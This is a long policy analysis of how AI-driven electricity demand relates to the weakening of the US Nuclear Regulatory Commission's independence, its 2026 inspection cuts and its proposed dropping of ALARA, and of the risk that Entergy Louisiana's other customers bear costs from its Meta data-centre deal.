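People who blame AI for weakening the NRC's independence may mean that AI companies caused the changes at the agency or that politicians used AI demand to justify them. A sceptic would reply that the changes would have happened anyway. The evidence for each claim is different.

Reactor start-ups had better access than other companies. Their leaders saw drafts of the executive orders and could suggest edits. About a dozen firms in the pilot programme each have a team inside the DOE to help them through its procedures, and the DOE showed them its rewritten safety rules before it showed the public. According to ProPublica's sources, the chief executive of at least one start-up personally recruited candidates for the DOGE team that worked on nuclear policy.

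Valar Atomics is a reactor company whose investors include Palantir's chief technology officer. When Cohen handed out Valar hats at the NRC's offices, the agency's ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules. More importantly, Valar was one of three companies suing the NRC to end its authority over their reactors. Lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss it, but Trump's appointees pushed for a settlement, and the career lawyer handling it left the agency. In June 2026 Valar started its reactor under the DOE's programme.

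Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta play no part in these episodes, though Amazon and Meta have indirect links. Amazon owns part of X-energy, Meta is paying Oklo in advance, and a company that funds a start-up also helps to fund its lobbying. Sam Altman had a closer link, because while running OpenAI he chaired Oklo until about a month before Trump signed the orders.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies put unprecedented pressure on regulators, but their evidence is mostly about how much power the companies wanted. They cite Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House and a report on OpenAI's plans, and put total demand at between five and fifty gigawatts by 2028. They connect this demand with a third executive order, which aims for five gigawatts of uprates. That target matches the lowest figure in a very wide range, which is weak evidence of influence, and companies can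 ask the government for electricity without asking it to weaken a safety agency.

Better evidence would be a request from an AI developer for a particular NRC decision, such as the renewal of a licence its contract depends on. Lobbying disclosures would be a poor guide because they list the agencies a company contacted and the general subject, but not what the company asked for. Letters about a pending application normally go into the NRC's public files, but a phone call to the White House, which now reviews the NRC's rules, would not appear there.

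The claim that AI served as a justification is much easier to support. Trump's order on the NRC mentions AI in its first paragraph, as one of the industries that nuclear energy can power. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) lists data centres first among the uses for advanced reactors. But most of the order on the NRC concerns other matters, including radiation science, foreign rivals and the blackouts in Spain and Portugal. It also aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050, and the roughly 13 GW in announced AI deals would cover about 4 percent of that increase, even counting the reactors that were already running.

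How much would have happened without AI depends on which change one looks at.

| Change | Connection with AI | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of NRC rules | None apparent | Applied to independent agencies generally |
| Firing Hanson | None apparent | Trump dismissed members of many other commissions |
| Loss of staff | Weak | About a third of those who left took a buyout offered across the government |
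| Faster licensing and new rules | AI is one of several stated reasons | Laws of 2019 and 2024 |
| Lighter NRC review of designs the DOE has tested | Helps start-ups that AI developers fund or buy from | Start-ups wanted it for all their customers |
| DOE approval of reactors for AI sites | AI is a stated purpose | Military and other federal needs |

Congress had been pressing for faster licensing for years. A 2019 law required the NRC to write new rules for advanced reactors, which the agency finished in March 2026, more than a year early, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, told the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Trump's order quotes that phrase as authority for much of what follows. But the word "unnecessarily" leaves the NRC considerable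 room to impose limits for safety, and the phrase does not require the White House to approve the NRC's rules.

AI demand looks like a minor cause of the NRC's loss of independence and a larger cause of the ways to bypass the agency. Trump was asserting control over independent agencies of every kind, including several unconnected to energy. The DOE seems very unlikely to have offered private companies federal land and reactor fuel for data centres without the AI boom. The boom also brought reactor start-ups orders and investment, which gave officials reason to listen to them.

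Carpenter and Moss's strict test for regulatory capture requires proof that an industry deliberately turned policy away from the public interest. The case against the start-ups comes closest to meeting it, because some of their leaders had the chance to suggest edits to the orders and three reactor companies sued to escape the NRC's authority. A critic would still have to show that the resulting policy is worse for the public, and the reactors are too new to know whether it is. The case against the hyperscalers fails earlier, because no one has shown that they asked for the change.

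### AI companies that sell licensing software

Large AI developers sell tools for nuclear licensing. Microsoft and others offer tools built on large language models that draft the documents a company must submit to build or run a reactor. These could save a great deal of time because an application can run to thousands of pages, much of it repeated from earlier applications. Westinghouse has its own AI products, and Idaho National Laboratory, part of the DOE, has agreed to use Microsoft's.

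Guerra and Khlaaf object that the drafting is part of the safety work. Engineers who write a safety case have to reason about how the plant could fail, compare designs, and explain why their choice is safe. A company that uses AI to generate the text may end up with a convincing document that nobody there fully understands. Guerra and Khlaaf add that a tiny mistake in a licensing document could have severe consequences, and that giving AI models sensitive nuclear data could help someone trying to build a weapon.

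The vendors describe a more modest role for the software. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, says the software learns from past licensing documents to produce drafts "ready for review and refinement" by engineers. The NRC's rules also require applicants to submit complete and accurate information, whoever or whatever wrote it. In 2024 the NRC and the British and Canadian regulators published principles that advise matching the scrutiny of an AI system to its autonomy and to the harm its failure could do. By that standard, a drafting tool with a careful editor is fairly low-risk. The objection about understanding still applies, because an applicant can check every number in a document without having thought through the design.

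The conflict of interest exists whether or not the tools work. The NRC's public files include a Microsoft presentation called *Microsoft AI for Nuclear Licensing*, dated 17 September 2024. Three days later, Constellation announced that Microsoft would buy the output of the Crane reactor, whose restart needs the NRC's approval. The timing may well be a coincidence, and the presentation concerned software. But Microsoft was presenting itself as able to help with licensing when it was about to become the main customer of a plant going through that process. Google will be in a similar position if Constellation uses Google's AI to plan uprates that need the NRC's permission and whose power Google will buy.

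The NRC has lost nearly eight people for each one it hired and now has fixed deadlines, so it has good reason to want software that reads applications for it. Trump's order makes it national policy to use "emerging technologies" to speed up the approval of new designs. If the NRC came to depend on a tool from Microsoft or Google, its independence could weaken because it would be reviewing plants that supply power to its own vendor.

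Using the same AI model to draft and review an application would also weaken the review. In a hypothetical case, an AI tool leaves 100 mistakes in an application, the applicant's engineers catch 80, and the NRC's reviewers catch 18 of the remaining 20, leaving two. If the reviewers instead use the same tool to choose which pages to check closely, they catch only half of the 20, because the tool has the same blind spots it had when drafting. Ten mistakes remain, although everyone has worked just as hard. People who check their own work have a similar problem.

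The NRC could deal with most of this cheaply by requiring applicants to disclose which model drafted which parts of an application, checking those parts with a different model, and refusing to buy review software from any company that has contracted to buy power from a plant under review.

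## Whether commercial pressure reduces nuclear safety margins

Constellation and Vistra can't deliver all the electricity they have sold to Google and Meta unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets some of their reactors run at higher power than their licences now allow. Vistra also needs permission to run some reactors for more years. These changes can bring a plant closer to its safety limits, though that isn't necessarily dangerous. The NRC has approved more than 170 power increases, known as uprates, since the 1970s. The worry is that an owner with a delivery date, or a regulator who knows the date, will accept a smaller safety margin than the evidence supports.

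### How an uprate uses margin

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions engineers expect in a plant and the point at which something fails. One of the most important concerns the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium fuel. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the chain reaction would stop but the fuel would keep producing heat, and the cladding would get hotter until emergency pumps refilled the reactor. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle, so the tubes could shatter when cold water reached them. NRC rules therefore require owners to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C) in such an accident.

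Suppose the calculated peak cladding temperature at one reactor is 1,900°F, 300°F below the limit. The heat that fuel gives off after a shutdown is roughly proportional to the power at which it was running. If the cladding starts at 600°F and its temperature rise is proportional to power, a 10 percent power uprate adds 130°F to the peak. The reactor still meets the rule, but its margin falls to 170°F, a little over half of what it was.

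In a real uprate, an owner can put most of the extra power into the cooler parts of the core and leave the hottest fuel much as it was. But operators still have less time to respond in an accident, faster water and steam wear the pipes sooner, and more neutrons strike the steel reactor vessel and make it brittle earlier.

Some uprates hardly reduce safety. Owners used to have to analyse accidents as if the reactor were running at 102 percent of its licensed power, because their instruments could misread the power by up to 2 percent. Since 2000, owners that install a meter accurate to 0.4 percent have been able to raise the reactor's power by 1.6 percent and keep the same accident analysis. At a 1,000 MW reactor, that adds 16 MW, worth about $13 million a year at an illustrative price of $100 per MWh.

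Larger uprates, of up to about 20 percent, usually require new turbines, pumps or transformers. The owner applies to amend its licence, and the public can request a hearing. NRC engineers then check the accident calculations, sometimes by running their own, and review the vessel, the pipes, the emergency pumps, the electrical systems and how much time operators would have to act. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that President Trump's order shrank, has usually reviewed the largest uprates too. After approval, operators raise the power in steps and check for vibration and leaks at each one.

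The NRC can approve a power increase that uses some of a plant's safety margin, as long as the plant would still give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Its review can miss problems. After the Quad Cities plant in Illinois raised its power by nearly 18 percent in 2002, the faster steam cracked a large metal component called the steam dryer, and pieces broke off. The repaired dryer cracked again the next year. Nobody was hurt, but neither the owner nor the NRC had predicted the damage.

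### How a contract could reach the reactor

A power contract with Google or Meta could affect how a reactor is run without anyone at either company contacting the control room. The reactor's owner makes hundreds of small decisions about when to stop it, and the contract changes how much each decision costs.

Refuelling is the main opportunity for repairs that need a cold reactor. An owner that finds a worn valve halfway through the cycle can shut down the reactor to fix it, at a cost of perhaps $2 million a day, or monitor it for up to a year until the next refuelling. Waiting is often reasonable, but it becomes less so as postponed repairs accumulate. An owner can also shorten the refuelling outage by doing more repairs at full power, which means taking a backup system out of service while the reactor might need it.

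Licences limit how long a reactor can run with failed safety equipment. If an emergency generator fails, for example, the operators often have 72 hours to repair it or shut down. But the owner can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to enforce the deadline, and the NRC sometimes agrees. A request is more persuasive when the grid is short of power, and large data centres make shortages more likely.

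The most serious way commercial pressure can reduce safety margins is by influencing the regulator. An inspector who wants a plant shut down has to defend that opinion against an owner who has figures for what the shutdown will cost, while the danger of continuing to run is usually a probability. Meta is now buying the output of a plant where the NRC gave way to the owner in such a dispute.

### Davis-Besse

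In August 2001, after inspectors had found cracks at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to examine the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The most vulnerable plants were to do so by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for its refuelling outage at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but the agency agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

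Workers examining the lid found that leaking boric acid, which reactors use in their cooling water, had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel. A stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's full pressure.

That December, the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that the agency had let the plant run past the deadline largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General's report also found that the NRC had in effect demanded proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the law lets it act when it lacks reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed the finding about motive. FirstEnergy had also given the agency misleading information about its earlier inspections, and later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. The company had risked an accident for about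 six more weeks of operation, and the reactor then stayed shut for two years.

The FirstEnergy case involved no technology company, so it is not evidence against AI contracts. It shows that an owner's revenue can influence the NRC even when the president cannot easily fire its members. A contract that makes a shutdown more expensive would strengthen the argument that worked in 2001. But FirstEnergy's false assurances also mattered a great deal, and an owner with a profitable contract has less reason to hide a problem that would take only a few weeks to fix.

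### Reactors sold into competitive markets

We can't infer how owners behave in general from one plant, and the best evidence on the whole fleet is more reassuring. Around 2000, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold or transferred nearly half of the country's roughly 100 reactors to companies that depended on market prices. Until then, state commissions had set rates to cover a utility's costs, so an idle reactor cost its shareholders relatively little. The new owners lost revenue every hour a reactor was idle, much as owners do under an AI contract.

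In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at reactors that moved to new owners with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected every reactor, such as a new NRC rule, and of any lasting difference between the two groups. Her measures included unplanned events that could start an accident, fires, serious enforcement actions and the radiation doses workers received. Safety did not deteriorate after the transfers, and if anything the estimates leaned towards improvement. At the same time, the transferred reactors produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that output rose by about 10 percent, mainly because outages became shorter.

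A likely explanation is that everyday safety and revenue usually go together. An industry official told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A company that maintains its pumps to avoid that cost also makes the plant safer.

The result doesn't show whether the sales changed the risk of very rare accidents. Fifty reactors observed for ten years give 500 reactor-years. At the NRC's benchmark for serious core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, one would expect 0.05 accidents in that time, or 0.1 if the sales had doubled the risk. Researchers would most probably have seen none either way. The NRC's assessments rated Davis-Besse well in the years just before 2002, while the hole in its reactor lid was growing.

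Hausman's finding is the strongest evidence that stronger commercial incentives alone do not seriously harm safety, and it should apply fairly well to AI contracts, though two differences weaken the comparison. Many of the companies that bought plants around 2000 were experienced operators who improved them, whereas a power contract doesn't bring in a new operator. The NRC also inspected plants much more then than it now plans to.

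### Fewer inspections

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the largest cut to reactor inspections since the current system began in 2000. The NRC staff paper behind the decision, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), gives the inspection hours for a typical two-reactor site.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
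|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem-solving and follow-up | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

In support of their case, the staff note that events that raised the risk of core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and that yearly emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half what they were in the system's first five years. Routine inspection time fell by only 7 percent over the same period. The staff also found that some inspections rarely found anything important. Two resident inspectors will stay at every operating plant, and owners must still correct every violation. *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that equipment installed after Fukushima has made the plants less risky.

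These are good reasons to inspect differently but weaker reasons to inspect so much less, because inspection may have helped produce the record. Emergency drills may go well because the staff know that someone will be watching. An NRC employee also told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. The staff paper itself lists among the drawbacks that hidden faults might escape notice and that early signs of decline might take longer to spot.

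Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, pointed out that the comparison with 2000 is somewhat misleading, because inspection time later rose to nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012. The cut from that peak is almost half. Crowell, who voted for most of the package, also noted that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident blamed the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting the ones already running.

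The important change for AI contracts is to engineering inspections, in which a team of specialists checks design work and modifications. Staff wanted to reduce them from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. Weaver wanted the new inspection to focus on recent plant upgrades for two years and then move to every third year, while Crowell wanted to keep it annual until the NRC had reviewed the results. The commissioners instead moved immediately to one inspection every three years, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). That averages 58 hours a year, a cut of almost 80 percent. The published total reduction of 38 percent is therefore probably too low, although the commissioners kept a smaller version of one team inspection that staff had planned to drop.

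Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reported that Chairman Ho Nieh responded that other inspections can sample engineering work when necessary. The NRC also has a separate procedure for inspecting uprates. Still, this is an odd time to send the engineering team less often, because owners are about to modify more reactors than they have for years. Constellation alone plans uprates at eleven reactors for Google.

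The commissioners also changed which problems inspectors record. Under the new criteria, "losses of margin that don't challenge operability" count as minor, and minor problems generally stay out of the public inspection reports. For example, if an emergency pump loses some of its spare capacity but would still work, the owner must fix it, but the problem generally won't be reported to nearby residents or to outside researchers studying whether margins are shrinking at plants with AI customers. The official who signed for the NRC's Midwestern region, which covers Davis-Besse, Clinton and Palisades, formally declined to concur with the paper.

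Staff also recommended fewer hours for checking boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse. They cited the industry's good performance and a survey.

### Radiation limits

Each year, a nuclear plant may expose a member of the public to no more than 100 millirem of radiation, about a third of what Americans receive from natural sources, and a worker to no more than 5,000. Another rule, known as ALARA, requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits, taking cost into account.

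The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", for the work it oversees, and in July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to do the same. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) describes the replacement as a "graded approach", with stricter precautions as doses get closer to the limit. The change was still pending in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

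ProPublica obtained DOE documents showing that the department was considering raising the fixed limit on public radiation exposure fivefold, to 500 millirem, and expected the NRC to follow. The NRC's proposal does not include that increase, but it would loosen some rules. Plants could get case-by-case exceptions to the public limit, workers could exceed some annual limits if their totals over several years stayed low enough, and a threshold for radioactive releases would rise.

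The NRC's main complaint about ALARA is that inspectors interpret "reasonably" differently, so owners spend money avoiding trivial doses or arguing about them. Nieh said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". Many radiation experts agree that regulators have sometimes applied the principle too strictly. The NRC also cites competition in artificial intelligence as a reason for urgency, which is a strange argument in a rule about radiation doses, since AI doesn't change how radiation affects people.

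ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, which holds that every extra dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. AIP reported that the NRC still considers the model the best basis for its rules. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the agency is abandoning ALARA even though it confirms the science behind it. Scientific American reported an NRC estimate that 100 millirem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. By the same model, 500 millirem a year would raise it to about 21.75 percent.

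Workers have more at stake. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told the magazine that someone who received the annual limit of 5,000 millirem every year of a career would have a 20 percent higher lifetime risk of cancer. Few workers come near that existing limit, partly because ALARA obliges plants to keep reducing doses. The NRC expects industry practice and the remaining rules to keep doses low without ALARA.

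Specialists have also criticised how the DOE reached its position. The department left its own radiation health team out of the discussions, according to ProPublica, and relied on an Idaho National Laboratory report compiled with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, said the report's writers "fundamentally mistake the science". John Wagner, the laboratory's director and the report's lead author, replied that respected experts read the evidence differently and that the report was meant to inform debate.

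The NRC's own estimate gives little support to the argument that ALARA costs more than it is worth, which someone could make while accepting the linear model. The agency estimates that its whole proposal would save industry only about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to reactors, and none to hospitals and other users of radioactive material, each reactor would save about $100,000 a year, which a large reactor earns in little more than an hour.

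The larger savings go to companies with new small designs, some of which plan to move reactors around the country and run them close to workers or the public. A DOE memo put shielding savings at $1 million to $2 million per reactor, using Valar Atomics' design as an example, and DOE staff thought looser limits could cut the cost of some new reactors by as much as 5 percent. Microsoft and Google gain almost nothing from these changes through their contracts with existing reactors, because plants like Clinton already have their concrete shielding. Amazon and Meta might gain a little through X-energy and Oklo, if their designs could use less shielding.

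Guerra and Khlaaf also object that people near a plant would accept extra exposure so that a private company can run AI models, with no clear benefit to themselves. This objection is most persuasive for a reactor that serves a single data centre, because a plant on the public grid also supplies its neighbours with electricity.

### The industry's own inspector

Nieh has defended the inspection cuts partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, does the most to maintain that culture. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. INPO monitors operating data, sends teams to the plants and spreads good practice, and the NRC relies on it to oversee some training. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

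INPO depends on its members' self-interest. An accident at one plant could close the others, so each owner has a reason to want its competitors to be careful. Insurers also consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. But membership is voluntary and INPO's assessments of individual plants are confidential, so it cannot replace a public regulator. Crowell made the same point when voting on the cuts. The NRC plans to wait until after a review due in December 2028 to consider whether its agreement with INPO needs updating.

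Start-ups have been slow to join INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only member among the nine companies in the DOE's pilot programme. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not decided how it would oversee very small reactors, which is a fair point for a company with no plant to operate. X-energy, backed by Amazon, and TerraPower, backed by Nvidia, had already joined.

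An AI developer that signs for power from a new reactor could require the operator to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that evaluates plant safety. This would cost the developer very little.

### Which measures would show a decline

An accident would come too late to serve as a warning, so the evidence has to come from smaller events. Most long-running measures are good, but they mainly cover the years before AI contracts.

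| Measure | What it shows now | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Events that raised the risk of core damage | About 60 percent fewer a year than in 2000 | There are few each year, and the data end in 2024 |
| Emergency shutdowns | About half the early-2000s rate, with a slight recent rise | They measure reliability better than hidden damage |
| Inspection findings above the lowest level | About 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than before | Fewer inspections will tend to produce fewer findings |
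| Failed drug and alcohol tests | 1,174 in 2025, the most in five years | The total depends on how many people the plants tested |
| Complaints of retaliation against staff | Rose in 2025 | People may have become more willing to complain |

Moltzen's *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (2026) gives the figure for failed tests and reports that the NRC now wants to scale back some of the testing. Morgan Lewis' *The Nuclear Industry at a Turning Point* (2026) describes the rise in complaints. Neither trend has any known connection to AI customers.

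The NRC's overall scorecard, which sorts reactors into five columns from best to worst, will be less helpful than it used to be. It never distinguished much between reactors. In mid-2019, 94 of 98 were in the top column, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Since January 2026, a problem of low to moderate significance no longer counts against a plant that finds it first, and several such problems no longer add up to move a plant from the second column to the third. The first change is sensible, because an owner penalized for reporting faults may stop looking for them, but both changes can improve a plant's rating without making it safer.

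The best early signs of shrinking safety margins would be how many repairs an owner postpones, how often it asks the NRC for extra time on a deadline, and how long its safety equipment is out of service. Owners have all of this information for their own plants, but only part of it is public. Crowell asked NRC staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators would show that the inspection cuts had gone too far. The commissioners' joint instructions require a broad assessment later but set no such test.

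Meta's payments for Clinton and Microsoft's for Crane should begin in 2027, just as the lighter inspections take effect, so any decline in safety will be hard to explain. Researchers could still use Hausman's method to separate the two effects, because the inspection cuts apply to every operating reactor and the AI contracts only to some. They could compare how reactors with and without contracts change after 2027, provided the NRC keeps collecting the same measures in the same way.

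## Utility contracts, state commissions and who pays if AI demand falls short

If Microsoft backed out of its contract with Constellation, Constellation's shareholders would take the loss, because the company sells into a competitive market. In much of the United States, however, each utility has a monopoly in its area, and a state commission sets rates that cover its costs. If such a utility builds a plant for an AI developer and the developer leaves, it can ask the commission to let it recover the cost from its other customers.

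### Why a utility wants a huge new customer

A regulated utility charges customers for fuel and wages without adding a profit. It earns its profit on the money shareholders have put into plants and lines, at a rate the commission sets. Suppose a utility spends $3.2 billion on plants, half of it from shareholders, and the commission allows a 10 percent return on that half. The profit in the first year is $160 million. If customers repay the cost evenly over thirty years, the annual profit shrinks each year and totals about $2.5 billion. If the utility had bought the same electricity from another company, it would usually have passed on the price and earned no profit. Utilities therefore have a reason to build rather than buy, a bias economists call the Averch–Johnson effect.

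A data centre can give a utility far more reason to build than households whose demand barely grows. Bloomberg's *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026) reported that Entergy, which supplies much of Louisiana, had raised its four-year spending plan by nearly a third to $57 billion, mainly to build gas plants for Meta.

Unlike Meta, which can choose where to build, Entergy's existing customers can't switch utilities. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard Law School paper, describes regional utilities competing for the same few technology companies. A utility can offer one of them a discount and, if the commission allows it, recover the difference from its other customers at no cost to its shareholders.

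Commissions can punish a utility by refusing to let it recover from customers any spending they judge imprudent. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), a filing by opponents of the Louisiana plants, cites the case of a South Carolina utility that abandoned a nuclear project in 2017. The state's commission found that the company had deliberately withheld information and barred it from recovering almost $2 billion.

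### Entergy Louisiana's contract with Meta

A very large customer often negotiates a special contract instead of paying a standard rate. Entergy Louisiana negotiated one with Laidley, then a Meta subsidiary, for Hyperion, a data centre in Richland Parish in northern Louisiana. In October 2024 Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission for permission to build three gas plants and the transmission to go with them. It filed the contract as evidence that it needed the plants but did not ask the commission to approve the contract. The commissioners therefore ruled on the plants but not on the contract that is supposed to cover their cost.

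During the review, the other parties and the commission's staff sent Entergy Louisiana more than 1,400 requests for information, according to the company's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). But Meta was not a party. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* records that consumer groups had tried to change that, arguing that they needed Meta in the case to fill gaps in the evidence.

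Four days before the hearing in July 2025, Entergy signed a settlement with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable-energy association. The signatories, including the staff, then asked the commissioners to vote without waiting for an administrative law judge to rule. They argued in their motion that this would show Meta and similar companies that the commission had "the flexibility and agility to act at the new speed of business".

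The commissioners voted four to one on 20 August 2025 to approve the settlement. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The three plants would produce 2,262 MW and cost $3.2 billion. The contract runs for fifteen years, and the customer can extend it up to three times, by five years each time.

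The settlement protects other customers by requiring Meta's side to pay a minimum monthly charge, a fee if it leaves early, and the cost of the substations and lines that serve only its site. A parent company guarantees some of the payments. Entergy must also tell the commission as soon as it knows a plant will cost more than planned.

Other terms favour Entergy. The commission exempted it from the usual competitive bidding on the grounds that Meta needed power quickly, which meant no rival could offer to build the plants for less. The cost of a new sixty-mile transmission line goes into general rates instead of being charged to Meta. Entergy will hold back some of Meta's payments to offset later costs, and if that money runs out, it may ask for a rate increase to restore its allowed profit. The plants also count as "system resources for all ELL [Entergy Louisiana] customers", which makes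 it easier to charge those customers for them if Meta leaves.

The public can see little of the information that would show whether the protections are adequate.

| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Sealed contract material | Commission staff, and parties that sign confidentiality agreements |
| The data centre's demand in megawatts, as estimated in the first case | Blacked out in the public copy of expert testimony |
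| What the data centre uses and pays each year | Commission staff and their delegates |
| How Meta forecast its demand and its jobs | Meta |

*Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, written for the consumer groups, contains the blacked-out figure. Entergy says that releasing the sealed material would harm both the company and its customers. That is reasonable for prices, which Entergy's next large customer could use to bargain, but much less convincing for the size of a data centre that people in the parish can see being built.

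### What Meta could leave behind

If customers repay the $3.2 billion evenly over thirty years, they pay about $107 million a year. Meta's contract ends after fifteen years, when half the cost, $1.6 billion, is still unpaid. If Meta left then, this would be a stranded cost, meaning the unrecovered cost of a plant that has lost its intended customer. An equal split among Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers would come to about $1,450 each, although factories would pay far more than households. Entergy would also collect a return on the unpaid balance.

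If Meta left after eight years and paid an exit fee covering the remaining seven, $1.6 billion of the plants' cost would still be unpaid, because the plants last twice as long as the contract. The commission could have prevented this by requiring Meta to repay the whole cost within fifteen years, which would have added about $107 million a year to its payments. Meta now expects to invest $50 billion in the site, according to Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny*, and the extra payments would total about 3 percent of that.

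Entergy's best answer is that it will need the plants anyway. Before the Meta deal, its long-term plan included two large gas plants and two smaller ones between 2041 and 2044, around when the contract would end. If the plan is right, other customers will take over plants that Meta has half paid off, which could be cheaper than building new ones. This is a good argument for three plants, though it depends on a forecast of demand more than fifteen years ahead.

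The argument is much weaker for the expansion, which would bring the total to ten gas plants when Entergy's old list had only four. In March 2026 Meta and Entergy announced seven more gas plants, along with up to 2,500 MW of solar power and 240 miles of high-voltage lines. S&P Global reported that the seven plants would produce 5.2 GW and cost $12.9 billion. WRKF's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026) puts the cost of the whole plan at $21.37 billion.

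If the new contract also lasted fifteen years, Meta could leave about $8 billion unpaid on the ten plants. *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (Shreveport-Bossier Journal, 2026) reports that the companies expect the two agreements to bring other customers about $2.65 billion in benefits. Customers would therefore come out ahead on average only if they had less than a one-in-three chance of having to pay the full $8 billion. If Entergy could find a use for half of the leftover capacity, that threshold would rise to about two in three. The calculation is rough, and it slightly understates the deal's value to customers because the benefits would arrive years before the costs.

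Costs can rise before any customer leaves. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of the first three plants was already over its original budget. Meta may pay for the overrun, because the settlement mentions a "true up" of its minimum charge, but the clause is not public. The settlement also does not specify how Entergy will pay for any capacity it buys from others to serve Meta. Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026) covered a consultant's estimate that the average customer's bill could rise by $8 or more if Entergy buys a power plant in Texas.

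### A new owner for the data centre

In October 2025 Meta announced a venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which holds 80 percent of it. Meta holds the other 20 percent. A new company, Beignet Investor, owns the data centre and has borrowed $27 billion. Meta rents the building on four-year leases and could leave as soon as 2033.

Earthjustice, acting for the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that a change in Laidley's ownership may have made the customer protections ineffective. Laidley, which signed the electricity contract, now belongs to Beignet, which owns only the data centre and has not signed a guaranty. The existing guaranty comes from a company that no longer owns Laidley. Earthjustice also notes that Beignet registered in Delaware on the day of the commission's vote. This suggests that Meta had been planning the change while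 the commission was considering the case, but it does not establish what Entergy knew.

Some of this is overstated. Laidley is still bound for fifteen years whatever Meta does about its lease, and a guaranty does not normally end because the guarantor has sold the company it covers. But whether this one would survive a sale depends on its wording, which is sealed, and it may have a cap. Investors got better protection, because Meta has promised to make up the difference if it leaves and selling the data centre doesn't repay the bondholders and Blue Owl.

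Consumer groups asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to obtain an uncapped guaranty from the new owner and a legal opinion that the guaranty was binding. Either would have cost Entergy very little. The commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

### How close the commission is to the utility

The Gulf States Newsroom obtained records showing that an Entergy executive wrote motions that commissioners adopted as their own in at least two cases. The clearest example is the August 2025 vote on the Meta plants, according to WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026). The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *August 20 2025 Minutes* (2025) record the motion as Commissioner Campbell's. The other side learned of the executive's role about a year later. Lawyers often give judges draft orders to sign, but they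 do it openly and the other side can object.

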